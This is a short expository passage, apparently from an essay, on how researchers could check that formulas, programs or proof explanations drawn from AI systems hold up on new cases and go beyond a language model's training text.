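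Researchers can test a formula or program directly on new cases, without teaching it to anyone first. An equation found from the planets should also predict the path of a comet that was not in the data, and a program extracted from a network trained on short sequences should be correct on long ones. For a proof, mathematicians who have studied an explanation could try to predict which changes to the assumptions would break the argument, or prove a related theorem without AI help. The people who resolved the sum-product conjecture have already passed a similar test, if they did the adapting themselves.

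With a language model, the new cases must also be ones that its training text doesn't answer. Otherwise people might do better only because the model pointed them to a good textbook, which would be useful teaching but wouldn't show that the model had learned anything beyond what its sources contain. If people don't improve, the result is harder to interpret, because the model might have learned a good rule that the researchers extracted badly or that people found too complicated to use.
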